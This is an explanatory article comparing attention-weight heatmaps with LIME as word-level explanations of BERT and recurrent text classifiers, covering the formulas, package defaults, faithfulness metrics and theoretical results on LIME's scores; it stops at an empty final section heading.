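# LIME and attention weights as explanations of deep text classifiers

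## Text classifiers, attention weights and post-hoc explanations

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text, such as positive or negative for a film review, or hateful or harmless for a social media post. Many classifiers today are deep neural networks, which turn the text into long lists of numbers and compute a label from them through many layers of arithmetic. Readers cannot tell from these numbers why a text received its label, so researchers have built methods that score each word and colour the text accordingly. Attention visualisation colours words by their attention weights, which the network computes on its way to the label. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) does not use the network's internal values, and instead scores words by how the output changes when some of them are removed. The two methods produce coloured texts that look much alike, which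 raises the question of whether one can substitute for the other.

### From words to a probability

Much of the work on explanations uses BERT, a network that Google researchers released in 2018. A classifier built on BERT, given the invented review "Slow start, but the acting is wonderful", first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). The vocabulary holds 30,000 tokens, and the software splits any word outside it into pieces. For example, "artist" would become "art" and "##ist" if the vocabulary lacked it (*A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, 2026). The software also adds a classification token, CLS, at the front and a separator token, SEP, at the end.

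Each token then gets a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT. This starting vector is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second sentence in tasks that use a pair. Twelve layers update the vectors in turn. In every layer, each token's vector takes in information from the others, so the final vector for "wonderful" also contains information about "acting" and "but".

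Only one of the final vectors goes on to the label. Devlin and colleagues multiply the CLS vector, $C$, by a matrix $W$ with one row per label, which gives one score per label, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p = \text{softmax}(CW^{\top})$$

Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If the review scores 2.2 for positive and 0 for negative, the probability of positive is $e^{2.2}/(e^{2.2}+e^{0})$, or about 0.90. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which covers fast classifiers, still describes this design but notes that the CLS vector drops useful information held in other tokens and the intermediate layers.

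### The attention formula

Attention is the step in which the vectors take in material from one another. BERT belongs to a family of networks called transformers, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built around this formula:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Every token's vector passes through three learned linear maps, which produce a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack these vectors with one row per token, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or a key. For a single token $i$ the formula comes to

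$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})},\qquad o_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}v_j$$

Here $q_i$ is the query of token $i$, while $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and the value of token $j$. The dot product $q_i\cdot k_j$ measures how well the query and key match. Softmax turns the scaled dot products into attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$, which are never negative and add up to one. The output $o_i$ is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. For example, three tokens with scaled dot products of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A weight sets only a token's share in the sum, so a token with a large weight adds almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero.

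Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing with $d_k$. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, and the division brings it back to 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push softmax into regions where its gradients, which training relies on, become extremely small.

Each layer of a transformer runs several of these operations in parallel. Each operation is called a "head" and has its own three maps, so different heads can link different tokens. The smaller BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so one short review yields 144 tables of weights, each with a row and a column for every token.

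### From weights to coloured words

Attention weights are easiest to display for a recurrent network, an older kind of network that reads the words in order and keeps a running vector. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mostly studies classifiers that do this in both directions, which gives a hidden state $h_t$ for every word $t$. One attention layer scores each $h_t$ against a query, using either a scaled dot product or a small neural network. Softmax turns the scores into weights $\alpha_t$, the layer computes the weighted sum $h_\alpha=\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$, and a final layer turns $h_\alpha$ into a probability. A single text comes with no outside question to supply the query, so the query is either a trained vector or left out, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) explains.

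Such a network has exactly one weight per word, so the weights can be displayed by shading each word, with darker shading for larger weights. In a negative film review from Jain and Wallace, the dark word is "waste", from "what a waste of time", and the classifier's output is 0.01, where 0 means negative. Jain and Wallace printed this heatmap to dispute the tempting conclusion that "waste" produced the output.

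BERT has no such single row of numbers. The usual recipe starts from the fact that the label depends on the final CLS vector. It takes the CLS row from each head's table in the last layer, that is, the weights with which CLS draws on every token. That still leaves twelve rows. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, give the two most common ways to merge $K$ heads into one score for token $t$:

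$$\text{average}_t=\frac{\alpha_t^{(1)}+\dots+\alpha_t^{(K)}}{K},\qquad \text{maximum}_t=\max\left(\alpha_t^{(1)},\dots,\alpha_t^{(K)}\right)$$

Averaging attention weights across heads can rank words differently from taking their maximum. Suppose one head gives "wonderful" a weight of 0.30 and "acting" 0.50, while another gives them 0.30 and 0.02. The average ranks "wonderful" higher, by 0.30 to 0.26, while the maximum ranks "acting" higher, by 0.50 to 0.30.

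The last step is to merge word pieces back into words. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) summed the weights going to a word's pieces and averaged the weights coming from them, so each word's outgoing weights still add up to one. If CLS gives "art" 0.12 and "##ist" 0.05, the display shows 0.17 for "artist". About 8% of the words in their data were split into pieces.

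Lai, Cai and Tan (2019) used this method in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, averaging the weights over heads. For one restaurant review, the ten highest-scored tokens included "ingredients" and "quick", but also "me", "I" and a full stop. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) also used the final layer's CLS weights in *HateXplain*, a collection of about 20,000 social media posts labelled for hate speech.

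BERT's design does not determine how to combine the attention weights from its heads and layers into an explanation. Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, listed the options. One can average the heads, multiply them or pick one, do the same with the layers, and then read the scores off the resulting table in one of four ways. With $H$ heads and $M$ layers, this gives $(2+H)\times(2+M)\times 4$ possible explanations of the same prediction, or 784 for the smaller BERT. Picking a good one is hard. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) reports that early trials with BERT-like models gave little hope of finding a single layer or head with plausible weights, and uses recurrent networks instead.

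Attention weights also have no sign, so a dark word in a heatmap may have pushed the classifier towards the label or away from it. Lopardo and colleagues show a sentiment example in which attention and LIME both score "questionable" highly, but LIME also marks it as counting against a positive verdict. Much of the attention weight can also fall on tokens that are not words. Clark and colleagues found that in BERT, before any training on a classification task, over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator token, SEP. Attention from the CLS token in the last layer was spread very evenly, with an average entropy of 3.89 nats, the same as a uniform distribution over about 49 tokens. A heatmap whose colour scale is fitted to the data can make small differences between such weights look large.

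### Post-hoc explanation and LIME

A post-hoc explanation is computed for a trained model without changing the model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a post-hoc method that makes many copies of a text with random words deleted and records the classifier's output for each copy. LIME then fits a small linear model to these outputs and uses its coefficients as word scores, which are positive for words that raise the probability of the label and negative for words that lower it.

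LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on classifiers that have no attention layer. However, it has to run the classifier many times, whereas attention weights are computed as part of the prediction. Lai and colleagues call attention a "built-in" source of word scores. This describes the computation accurately, but it doesn't establish that a coloured display of the weights explains the label. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that this further claim needs the same testing as any post-hoc method.

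### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which earlier papers often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's prediction depends on. Plausibility is how well the explanation matches what people consider good reasons for the label. Suppose a classifier labels a review negative because it contains the word "sequel", which appeared mostly in negative reviews in the training data. An explanation that marks "sequel" is faithful but implausible, while one that marks "boring" is plausible but unfaithful.

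Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model made the forecast. They rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness, since a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. They also want faithfulness measured in degrees, because every explanation simplifies and a determined critic will always find some input on which it fails.

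An explanation is stable if it changes little when the run, settings or wording change but the prediction does not. LIME's explanation of the same text can vary between runs because its random deletions differ, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking the sources of uncertainty in LIME's procedure. A fixed network gives the same attention weights for the same text every time, although a small change of wording may shift them. Stability is worth little by itself, since a method that always marked the first word would be perfectly stable.

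To measure plausibility, researchers usually compare the scores with a human rationale, the words that annotators marked as the reason for a label. For HateXplain, two or three crowdworkers highlighted each hateful or offensive post, marking about 5.5 tokens on average, while the average post in the collection has 23.4. Annotators do not fully agree. On the film reviews in the *ERASER* benchmark (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), individual annotators matched the majority with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. People mark words but BERT works on word pieces, so *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) counts all the pieces of a word as marked if the annotators marked any of them.

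### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Faithfulness has no answer key of this kind, so DeYoung and colleagues test it by deletion. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that model $m$ gives to its predicted label $j$ for the text $x$, let $r$ be the highest-scored words, and let $x\setminus r$ be the text without them:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j$$

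Say the classifier gives the invented review a probability of 0.90 for positive. Without "acting" and "wonderful", the probability is 0.30, and with only those two words it is 0.85. Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Higher comprehensiveness is better, because a large fall means that the prediction depended on the words. Lower sufficiency is better, despite the name, because a small fall means that the words alone are almost enough to produce the prediction. Both can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness means that the probability rose when the supposedly important words were removed.

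LIME and attention give words graded scores, so researchers have to choose how many words count as the highest-scored. DeYoung and colleagues use the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. Mathew and colleagues use five tokens, the average rationale length in their dataset. DeYoung and colleagues also average results over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens, so that the results depend less on a single cut-off.

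Deleting words produces text unlike anything in the training data, and Bastings and Filippova warn that the probability may fall because the text is strange rather than because an important word is missing. Mihaila notes that deletion can also miss an important word, because a network with redundant pathways can keep its prediction without it. Scores also depend on the classifier, so a comprehensiveness of 0.60 is hard to interpret without a baseline. DeYoung and colleagues therefore print the results for randomly scored words next to those for each method.

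### Two questions about an attention display

People look at attention displays to learn which words a prediction depended on or where information moves inside the model. Bastings and Filippova found that papers on attention as explanation often have the first goal without stating it, and that the intended user is usually a developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. They see no compelling reason for that user to rely on attention when other methods score input words directly.

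The meaning of an attention weight depends on where it is in the network. Before the last layer of BERT, eleven earlier layers have mixed the vector at the position of "wonderful" with the rest of the review. A large weight on that position therefore applies to the mixture, and the word itself may be only a small part of it. The hidden states of a recurrent network also mix neighbouring words.

The blending doesn't matter to someone studying the network's internals. Clark and colleagues wanted to know which tokens the heads connect, and the weights record this. One head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs and picks the right word 86.8% of the time, against 40.0% for a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. Another head in that layer links nouns with their determiners with 94.3% accuracy, and one in layer 5 finds an earlier mention of the same person or thing in 65%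 of cases. None of these findings is about the label a classifier predicts. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) likewise finds that attention weights, apart from those of the classification token, mostly encode relations between tokens and do not necessarily indicate the output.

Researchers can trace information through the whole network by combining the attention tables of successive layers. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) describes one such method, attention rollout, which also allows for skip connections, the shortcuts that carry a vector past a layer unchanged. But a large weight in these tables may have little effect on the output. Clark and colleagues found that from layer 5 onwards, changing the attention to SEP hardly changes BERT's output, and they suspect that a head attends to SEP when it has nothing to link.

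LIME can help show only which words a prediction depended on. It deletes words from the input and records the resulting probability, without examining the network's attention heads or layers. Two networks that return the same probabilities for the same altered copies of a review therefore get identical LIME scores, even if they work differently inside.

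## How LIME assigns weights to words

LIME makes perturbed copies of a text by removing words, runs the classifier on them, and fits a linear regression, called the surrogate model, to the classifier's outputs. Each word's score is its coefficient in this regression. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME for images and tables as well as text, so their description leaves some choices open. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) sets out the text version as the public LIME package runs it by default.

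### Making the perturbed texts

LIME first lists the $d$ distinct words of the text. The review "Slow start, but the acting is wonderful" has seven, so $d=7$. LIME then represents each perturbed copy $i$ of the text as a row $z_i$ of $d$ ones and zeros, where $z_{ij}=1$ means that the copy still contains word $j$. The original text is a row of ones. The surrogate model takes only these rows as input, regardless of which vectors the classifier computes from the text.

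To make a copy, LIME draws the number of words to remove, $s$, uniformly from 1 to $d$. It then picks $s$ of the distinct words at random and removes every occurrence of each. With $s=2$, LIME might remove "but" and "wonderful" from the review and leave "Slow start, the acting is". The classifier then returns a probability for this fragment. By default, the code makes 4,999 such copies and adds the original, so the classifier returns 5,000 outputs.

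Because $s$ is uniform, a long text yields about as many copies with 5% of the words missing as with 95% missing. The package's image version instead removes each patch of the image with probability one half, so nearly every copy of an image with many patches loses about half of them. The uniform draw also leaves one copy in $d$ with no words, or about 714 of the 4,999 copies for the seven-word review. That review has only 127 possible copies, so each turns up many times. A text with 30 distinct words has more than a billion possible copies, and 4,999 random draws cover very few of them.

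LIME's code separates words by splitting the text at every character that is not a letter, a digit or an underscore, so punctuation stays in all the copies and never gets a score. This also splits "isn't" into "isn" and "t", so LIME can remove and score the two parts of a negation separately. "Good" and "good" count as different words. Users can supply their own splitting rule.

### Weighting the copies by distance

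A copy that has lost one word tells more about the original than a copy that has lost almost all of them, so LIME gives it more weight in the regression. The weight depends on the cosine distance between the copy's row and the original's row of ones. If $s$ words are missing, the dot product of the two rows is $d-s$, and their lengths are $\sqrt{d-s}$ and $\sqrt{d}$. The cosine distance is one minus the dot product divided by the two lengths, which simplifies to $1-\sqrt{1-s/d}$. The weight is

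$$\pi_i=\exp\left(-\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{1-s_i/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where $\nu$ is the bandwidth. At the default of $\nu=0.25$, a copy without 20% of its words has a weight of 0.91. The weight falls to 0.50 with half of the words missing and to 0.02 with 90% missing. An empty copy has a weight of 0.0003.

As Mardaoui and Garreau point out, the weight LIME gives an altered text depends only on how many words are missing. Removing "not" from a review puts it as far from the original as removing "the", even if removing "not" reverses the classifier's prediction and removing "the" has no effect.

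LIME is also only loosely local at its default setting. In a long text, the copies are missing 30% of their words on average, even after weighting. Copies missing more than half of their words carry about 18% of the total weight, nearly as much as copies missing a tenth or less. The scores therefore depend partly on how the classifier behaves on these fragments, many of which a person would struggle to read.

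For a text with 100 distinct words, only about 50 of the 4,999 copies are missing exactly one word, so many words are never removed on their own. A word's LIME score is therefore closer to its average effect across many copies with words removed than to the change in probability from deleting only that word.

Papers report the default bandwidth differently. The code for text sets it to 25 but multiplies the cosine distance by 100, which is equivalent to $\nu=0.25$ on the unscaled distance. The code also takes a square root that is missing from the formula in Ribeiro and colleagues, $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, so the default in their notation is $\sigma\approx 0.35$. Some papers give 0.75 instead. In the LIME documentation, that number belongs to the rule for tables, where the default is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns.

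Confusing the scales changes the weights considerably. With $\nu=0.75$, a copy missing 90% of its words would have a weight of 0.66 instead of 0.02. An implementation that uses a bandwidth of 25 but omits the factor of 100 gives all copies practically the same weight. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and changing it can reverse the sign of a score.

### Fitting the surrogate model

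Let $y_i$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the label for copy $i$. LIME looks for an intercept $\beta_0$ and coefficients $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_d$ that make the following loss as small as possible:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j^2$$

The first part is the squared error of the surrogate model, with close copies counting for more. The second part is a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero, as in ridge regression. The code sets $\lambda=1$. Mardaoui and Garreau note that with 5,000 copies and a few dozen distinct words, the first part is so much larger that the penalty hardly matters, and they set $\lambda=0$ in their analysis.

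The surrogate model's prediction for a text is the intercept plus the coefficients of the words that are present. A coefficient of 0.14 therefore means that removing the word lowers the surrogate's predicted probability by 0.14. An introductory post in the LIME repository gives the example of a random forest of 500 decision trees that classified newsgroup posts as atheism or Christianity. The forest gave one newsgroup post a probability of 0.57 for atheism, and LIME assigned coefficients of 0.14 to "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP". Removing both words should lower the probability to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the forest's actual output was close to that.

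Both words belong to the message header and have nothing to do with religion. The forest had classified the post correctly, but for a bad reason that its test accuracy of 92.4% did not reveal.

The linear surrogate does not always fit the classifier well. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that if the classifier is highly non-linear even near the text being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested estimating the quality of the fit on the perturbed texts and reporting it to the user. The code computes a weighted $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a surrogate that does no better than always predicting the average, but the package's standard display omits it.

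### A worked example: "not good"

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "not good" a 0.1 probability of being positive and "good" a 0.9 probability. It gives 0.5 to both "not" and an empty text, since neither contains an opinion. To keep the arithmetic simple, we weight these four texts equally and set the penalty to zero.

When the four texts have equal weights, the coefficient of a word is the average probability with the word minus the average without it. For "not" this is $(0.1+0.5)/2-(0.9+0.5)/2=-0.4$. For "good" it is $(0.1+0.9)/2-(0.5+0.5)/2=0$. The intercept is 0.7, so the surrogate model predicts 0.7 for the texts without "not" and 0.3 for the texts with it.

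| Text | Classifier | Surrogate model |
|---|---|---|
| not good | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| good | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| not | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| (empty) | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Every prediction is off by 0.2, so the squared errors add up to 0.16. The squared deviations of the classifier's outputs from their mean add up to 0.32, so $R^2$ is $1-0.16/0.32=0.5$.

A display of these scores would colour "not" and leave "good" blank, even though "good" changes the probability by 0.4 whether or not "not" is present. Adding "good" to an empty text raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, and adding it to "not" lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.1. The two effects cancel in the average. The score of "not" is also an average of two effects, −0.8 when "good" is present and 0 when it is absent.

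The surrogate model has no way to express that the effect of one word depends on another. One more term would be enough to reproduce all four outputs exactly:

$$0.5+0.4\,z_{\text{good}}-0.8\,z_{\text{not}}z_{\text{good}}$$

LIME scores single words and leaves out pairs of words. A text with 30 distinct words has 435 pairs, so including them would give a long table to a user who wanted a short explanation. Whatever the pairs contribute either ends up in the scores of single words or is lost as error.

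The package's actual defaults give different numbers for the same classifier. With two words, $s$ is 1 or 2, so about half of the copies are empty and the rest split evenly between "good" and "not". The original appears once in 5,000 texts. Empty copies get almost no weight, so the two one-word texts get nearly all of it. The scores are about −0.31 for "not" and +0.09 for "good". The surrogate model predicts 0.59 for "not good", the text it is supposed to explain, while the classifier gives 0.1.

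The reported $R^2$ would still be about 0.99, because the surrogate fits the one-word texts almost perfectly. The penalty also matters here, since the score of "good" would be slightly negative without it. This is less of a problem in longer texts, where copies that keep both words carry a little over half of the weight. Even so, $R^2$ measures the fit over all the copies, so a high value does not guarantee a good fit at the original text.

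When words interact, LIME can also spread credit over several of them. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016), a recurrent network labels "This is not bad." as positive, and LIME gives positive scores to both "not" and "bad", although only the combination produces the label. Suppose a classifier gives 0.9 when both words are present and 0.1 when either or both are missing. If LIME weights all four combinations equally, each word gets +0.4, and the surrogate predicts −0.1 for the empty text, which is not a valid probability. A reader who sees "bad" coloured as a positive word might conclude that the network has learned something absurd, even though it handled the negation correctly.

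*Nothing Else Matters* (2016) proposes if-then rules in place of linear scores. For the first example, a rule could be that if the text contains "not" and "good", the label is negative, whatever the other words are. Such a rule shows both the combination of words and when the rule applies. In simulated experiments, these rules did better than LIME's linear explanations. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, still lists an overly simple surrogate model as one reason LIME may misrepresent a classifier.

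### Choosing which words to show

Few users want a score for each of 100 words, so LIME shows only the $K$ most important. Ribeiro and colleagues built this limit into the definition of the explanation:

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here $G$ is the set of linear models, $\mathcal{L}$ is the weighted squared error between the surrogate $g$ and the classifier $f$, and $\Omega(g)$ is infinite if $g$ uses more than $K$ words. Finding the best $K$ words exactly is impractical because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 words from 100.

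LIME selects words with the Lasso, a regression that penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients and so sets many of them to exactly zero. Relaxing the penalty step by step gives more words nonzero coefficients, and LIME keeps $K$ of these words. Ordinary least squares, which has no penalty, then gives them their final weights.

The current code still offers the Lasso but does not use it by default. Instead, it picks a method based on $K$, which is 10 unless the user changes it. If $K$ is more than six, the code fits a ridge regression to all the words with a tiny penalty of 0.01 and keeps the $K$ words with the largest coefficients, ignoring sign. If $K$ is six or fewer, it uses forward selection, which starts with no words and repeatedly adds the one that improves the fit most. Choosing six words out of 100 this way takes 585 small regressions, but no further runs of the classifier.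 In both cases, the code then fits the final ridge regression, with $\lambda=1$, to the chosen words only.

The final fit, which uses only the selected words, can change their scores. A copy of the text that is missing one word is usually missing others too, so the remaining coefficients absorb part of the effect of the dropped words. The same word can therefore get a somewhat different score when the user asks for 6 words instead of 10. A word without highlighting in the display was not selected, but its score in the full regression is not necessarily zero. Mardaoui and Garreau leave the selection step out of their analysis, so their theorems apply to the scores of the full regression.

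The package displays the result as a bar chart next to the coloured text. The word with the largest score always gets the full colour and the others are shaded in proportion, so a text whose largest score is 0.02 can look as vivid as one whose largest score is 0.4. The bars show the difference because they use a fixed scale from 0 to 1 and come with numbers. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) covers languages written from right to left, for which LIME's word displays do not render properly.

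By default, the LIME package explains label number 1, which may not be the label the classifier predicted. With two labels, this only reverses the signs of the weights, because the two probabilities add up to one. With more labels, LIME uses the same 5,000 outputs to fit a separate surrogate model for each label the user requests, and "wonderful" may count for one label and against two others. Attention weights, by contrast, are the same for every label.

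### Deletion, mask tokens and repeated words

By default, LIME deletes words and closes the gap. This is harmless for a classifier that ignores word order, such as one that only counts words. But BERT adds a vector for each token's position, so deleting "Slow" from the start of the review shifts all the other words one place to the left and changes their starting vectors. Deletion can also produce fluent text with the opposite meaning, as when "not good" becomes "good".

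The alternative is to replace the word with a placeholder, which keeps the other words in their places and marks where a word is missing. The LIME package uses the made-up word "UNKWORDZ" by default. For BERT, a more natural choice is its own mask token, which stood for hidden words during its original training. The ferret library for explaining transformers masks tokens by default instead of deleting them. It also scores BERT's tokens rather than whole words, so a word split into two tokens gets two scores.

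In the LIME package, whether words are deleted or replaced with a placeholder depends on how repeated words are treated. By default, LIME treats all occurrences of a word as one feature. For "a good cast, but not a good film", it deletes both instances of "good" together and gives them a single score and the same colour in the display, although the first is praise and the second is part of a complaint. In the other mode, LIME treats each position as a separate feature and replaces removed words with the placeholder, so the two instances can get different scores.

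By default, LIME gives each distinct word in a text one score. It can also score each occurrence separately, but its documentation recommends this mode only for classifiers that use word order, which include BERT and all recurrent networks. Attention gives each occurrence its own weight, so a researcher who applies LIME to BERT with the default setting and compares the two rankings has to decide how to handle repeated words.

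Neither mode records word order in the surrogate model. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the general problem with an image classifier that labels sepia photographs as "retro". The presence or absence of patches cannot explain this classifier, because every patch is sepia. Likewise, the presence or absence of words cannot explain a text classifier that reacts to word order or text length.

### Cost and access

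LIME's running time is mostly the classifier's running time multiplied by the number of copies. Using 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees in under 3 seconds on a laptop. For Inception, a large image network, one explanation took about 10 minutes. Graphics processors are much faster now, but an explanation with default settings still takes 5,000 runs of the classifier, compared with one for the prediction itself. If a server handles 500 texts per second, one explanation takes 10 seconds, and explanations for 10,000 texts take more than a day.

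Attention weights require no extra runs of the model, and the user only has to save them and merge the heads and word pieces. This is an advantage when colouring every text in a large collection or showing a display while a user is typing.

The figure of 5,000 is adjustable, and other software often uses fewer copies. ferret uses the square of the number of tokens, up to a maximum of 5,000, which gives 900 copies for a text of 30 tokens. Captum, a library of explanation methods for neural networks, has a version of LIME that defaults to only 50. Many reviews contain more than 50 distinct words, so the outputs for 50 copies cannot determine all the coefficients without the penalty. Using fewer copies therefore takes less computation but gives noisier scores. Knab and colleagues list LIME's running time among its five main problems and note that attempts to fix one can make another worse.

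LIME takes less computation than some other post-hoc methods. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* attributes LIME's popularity to its speed relative to exact SHAP and its ability to work with any classifier. SHAP scores each word with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, and the exact calculation goes through every subset of the words.

The user gives LIME a function that takes a list of texts and returns a probability for each label. The classifier behind it can be a random forest, BERT or a service run by another company, although a service that charges per request would bill the user for all 5,000 texts. If the function returns only a label, LIME can still run on ones and zeros in place of probabilities, but it misses every change too small to flip the label. To display attention weights, a user must be able to read them out of the model. A company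 that rents access to a classifier may not allow this, but the user can still run LIME.

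## Mathematical results on what LIME and attention measure

LIME's scores vary between runs, but Mardaoui and Garreau proved that they converge to fixed values as the number of perturbed copies of the text grows, and derived a formula for these values. Lopardo and colleagues later applied the formula to a classifier with a single attention layer, which is simple enough that one can derive how LIME's scores relate to the attention weights.

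### The values that LIME's scores approach

The proof covers every classifier whose output stays within fixed limits, as a probability does. As the number of copies grows, the scores approach a vector $\beta$ that depends on the classifier, the text and the bandwidth, but not on the random draw. The exact formula for $\beta$ is long. It becomes readable if the bandwidth is so large that all copies count equally and the text has many distinct words. The score of word $j$ is then

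$$\beta_j\approx 3\left(\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid j\text{ kept}\right]-\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid k\text{ kept}\right]\right)$$

$X$ is a copy of the text with words removed at random, $f(X)$ is the classifier's output for it, and $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid j\text{ kept}]$ is the average output over the copies that still contain word $j$. The formula subtracts the mean of these averages across all words from the average for word $j$, then multiplies the difference by three.

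Comparing the copies that contain a word with the copies that don't would give misleading scores, because a copy that keeps one word usually keeps many others. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if a long text contains "wonderful" and 0 otherwise. Two thirds of the copies that keep "acting" also keep "wonderful", against one third of the copies without "acting". The simple comparison would therefore give "acting" a score of 1/3, although the word doesn't affect the output. In the formula, the average for "acting" is 2/3 and the average over all words is also about 2/3, so "acting" gets zero. "Wonderful" gets $3\times(1-2/3)=1$, which is the amount it adds to the output.

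Mardaoui and Garreau also plot the constants in the exact formula for a text with 30 distinct words. At the default bandwidth of 0.25, the constants are already close to their large-bandwidth values, so the short formula also roughly describes LIME in ordinary use.

The limit is linear in the classifier, so if one classifier adds up the outputs of two others, its LIME scores are the sums of theirs. A random forest averages many decision trees, so its scores are the averages of the trees' scores. With a finite number of copies, this holds up to sampling noise, or exactly if LIME uses the same copies for every classifier, because regression coefficients are linear in the outputs being fitted. Attention weights have no such rule, since the weights of two networks don't determine how to combine them into an explanation of the networks' summed output.

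### Linear models and decision trees

The averages in the formula are hard to compute for most classifiers, so Mardaoui and Garreau studied models that a person can already read, where it is clear what a good explanation would look like. If LIME failed on these models, there would be little reason to trust it on BERT.

Their linear model works on TF-IDF values. The TF-IDF value of a word is high if the word is frequent in the text and rare in the rest of the collection. The software rescales the values of each text so that their squares add up to one. The model multiplies the value $\phi_j$ of each word by a fixed coefficient $\lambda_j$ and adds up the results. For a long text in which no single word dominates, LIME's scores approach

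$$\beta_j\approx 1.36\,\lambda_j\,\phi_j$$

A word that contributes 0.60 to the output gets a score of about 0.82. The score is about 1.36 times the contribution because, when LIME removes other words, the remaining values are rescaled upward so that their squares still add up to one. In the copies that keep a given word, its TF-IDF value is about 1.225 times the original on average. In the copies that keep some other word, the given word remains two thirds of the time with a value about 1.155 times the original, for an average of 0.770. The formula then gives $3\times(1.225-0.770)\approx 1.36$. This factor is the same for every word, so it doesn't change the order or signs of the scores.

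The derivation assumes a large bandwidth, but its predictions very closely matched the results of 100 runs with default settings on a Yelp review with 29 distinct words. At a much smaller bandwidth, the predicted scores were too large.

Mardaoui and Garreau's decision tree returns 1 if the text contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". Otherwise it returns 0. With $z=1$ for a word that is present and $z=0$ for one that is missing, the tree is

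$$g=z_{\text{food}}+z_{\text{about}}\,z_{\text{everything}}-z_{\text{food}}\,z_{\text{about}}\,z_{\text{everything}}$$

By linearity, each word's score is the sum of its scores in the three terms. For a long text and a large bandwidth, the limit formula gives each word in a product of $p$ words a score of $6/((p+1)(p+2))$, which is 1 for a single word, 0.5 for each word in a pair and 0.3 for each word in a triple. "Food" therefore gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, while "about" and "everything" get 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 each. All other words score close to zero. In 100 default runs on a review with 35 distinct words, LIME's scores again matched the theory, this time with the formula for the default bandwidth.

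The ranking makes sense. A method that deletes one word at a time would have missed it, because if a review contains all three words, no single deletion changes the tree's output and each word would get a score of zero. LIME detects their influence because it removes many words at once.

But a reader can't infer the rule from the scores alone. A classifier that adds 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the other two words would get the same scores, because a linear regression reproduces a linear function exactly. Yet for a text with "about" and "everything" but without "food", that classifier returns 0.4, while the tree returns 1.

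LIME for tabular data provably gives a score of zero to any column that the model ignores. Mardaoui and Garreau could not prove the same for ignored words in text, and their formula shows that it is false for very short texts. For example, suppose a text has three words and the classifier returns 1 only if the first two are both present. If all copies have equal weight, the third word gets a score of −0.17. Every copy except the original has lost at least one word, so the classifier returns 1 for such a copy only if the third word is the one missing, and the regression gives that word a negative score. For a text of ten words, the score of an ignored word is only −0.01.

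### How many copies the guarantee requires

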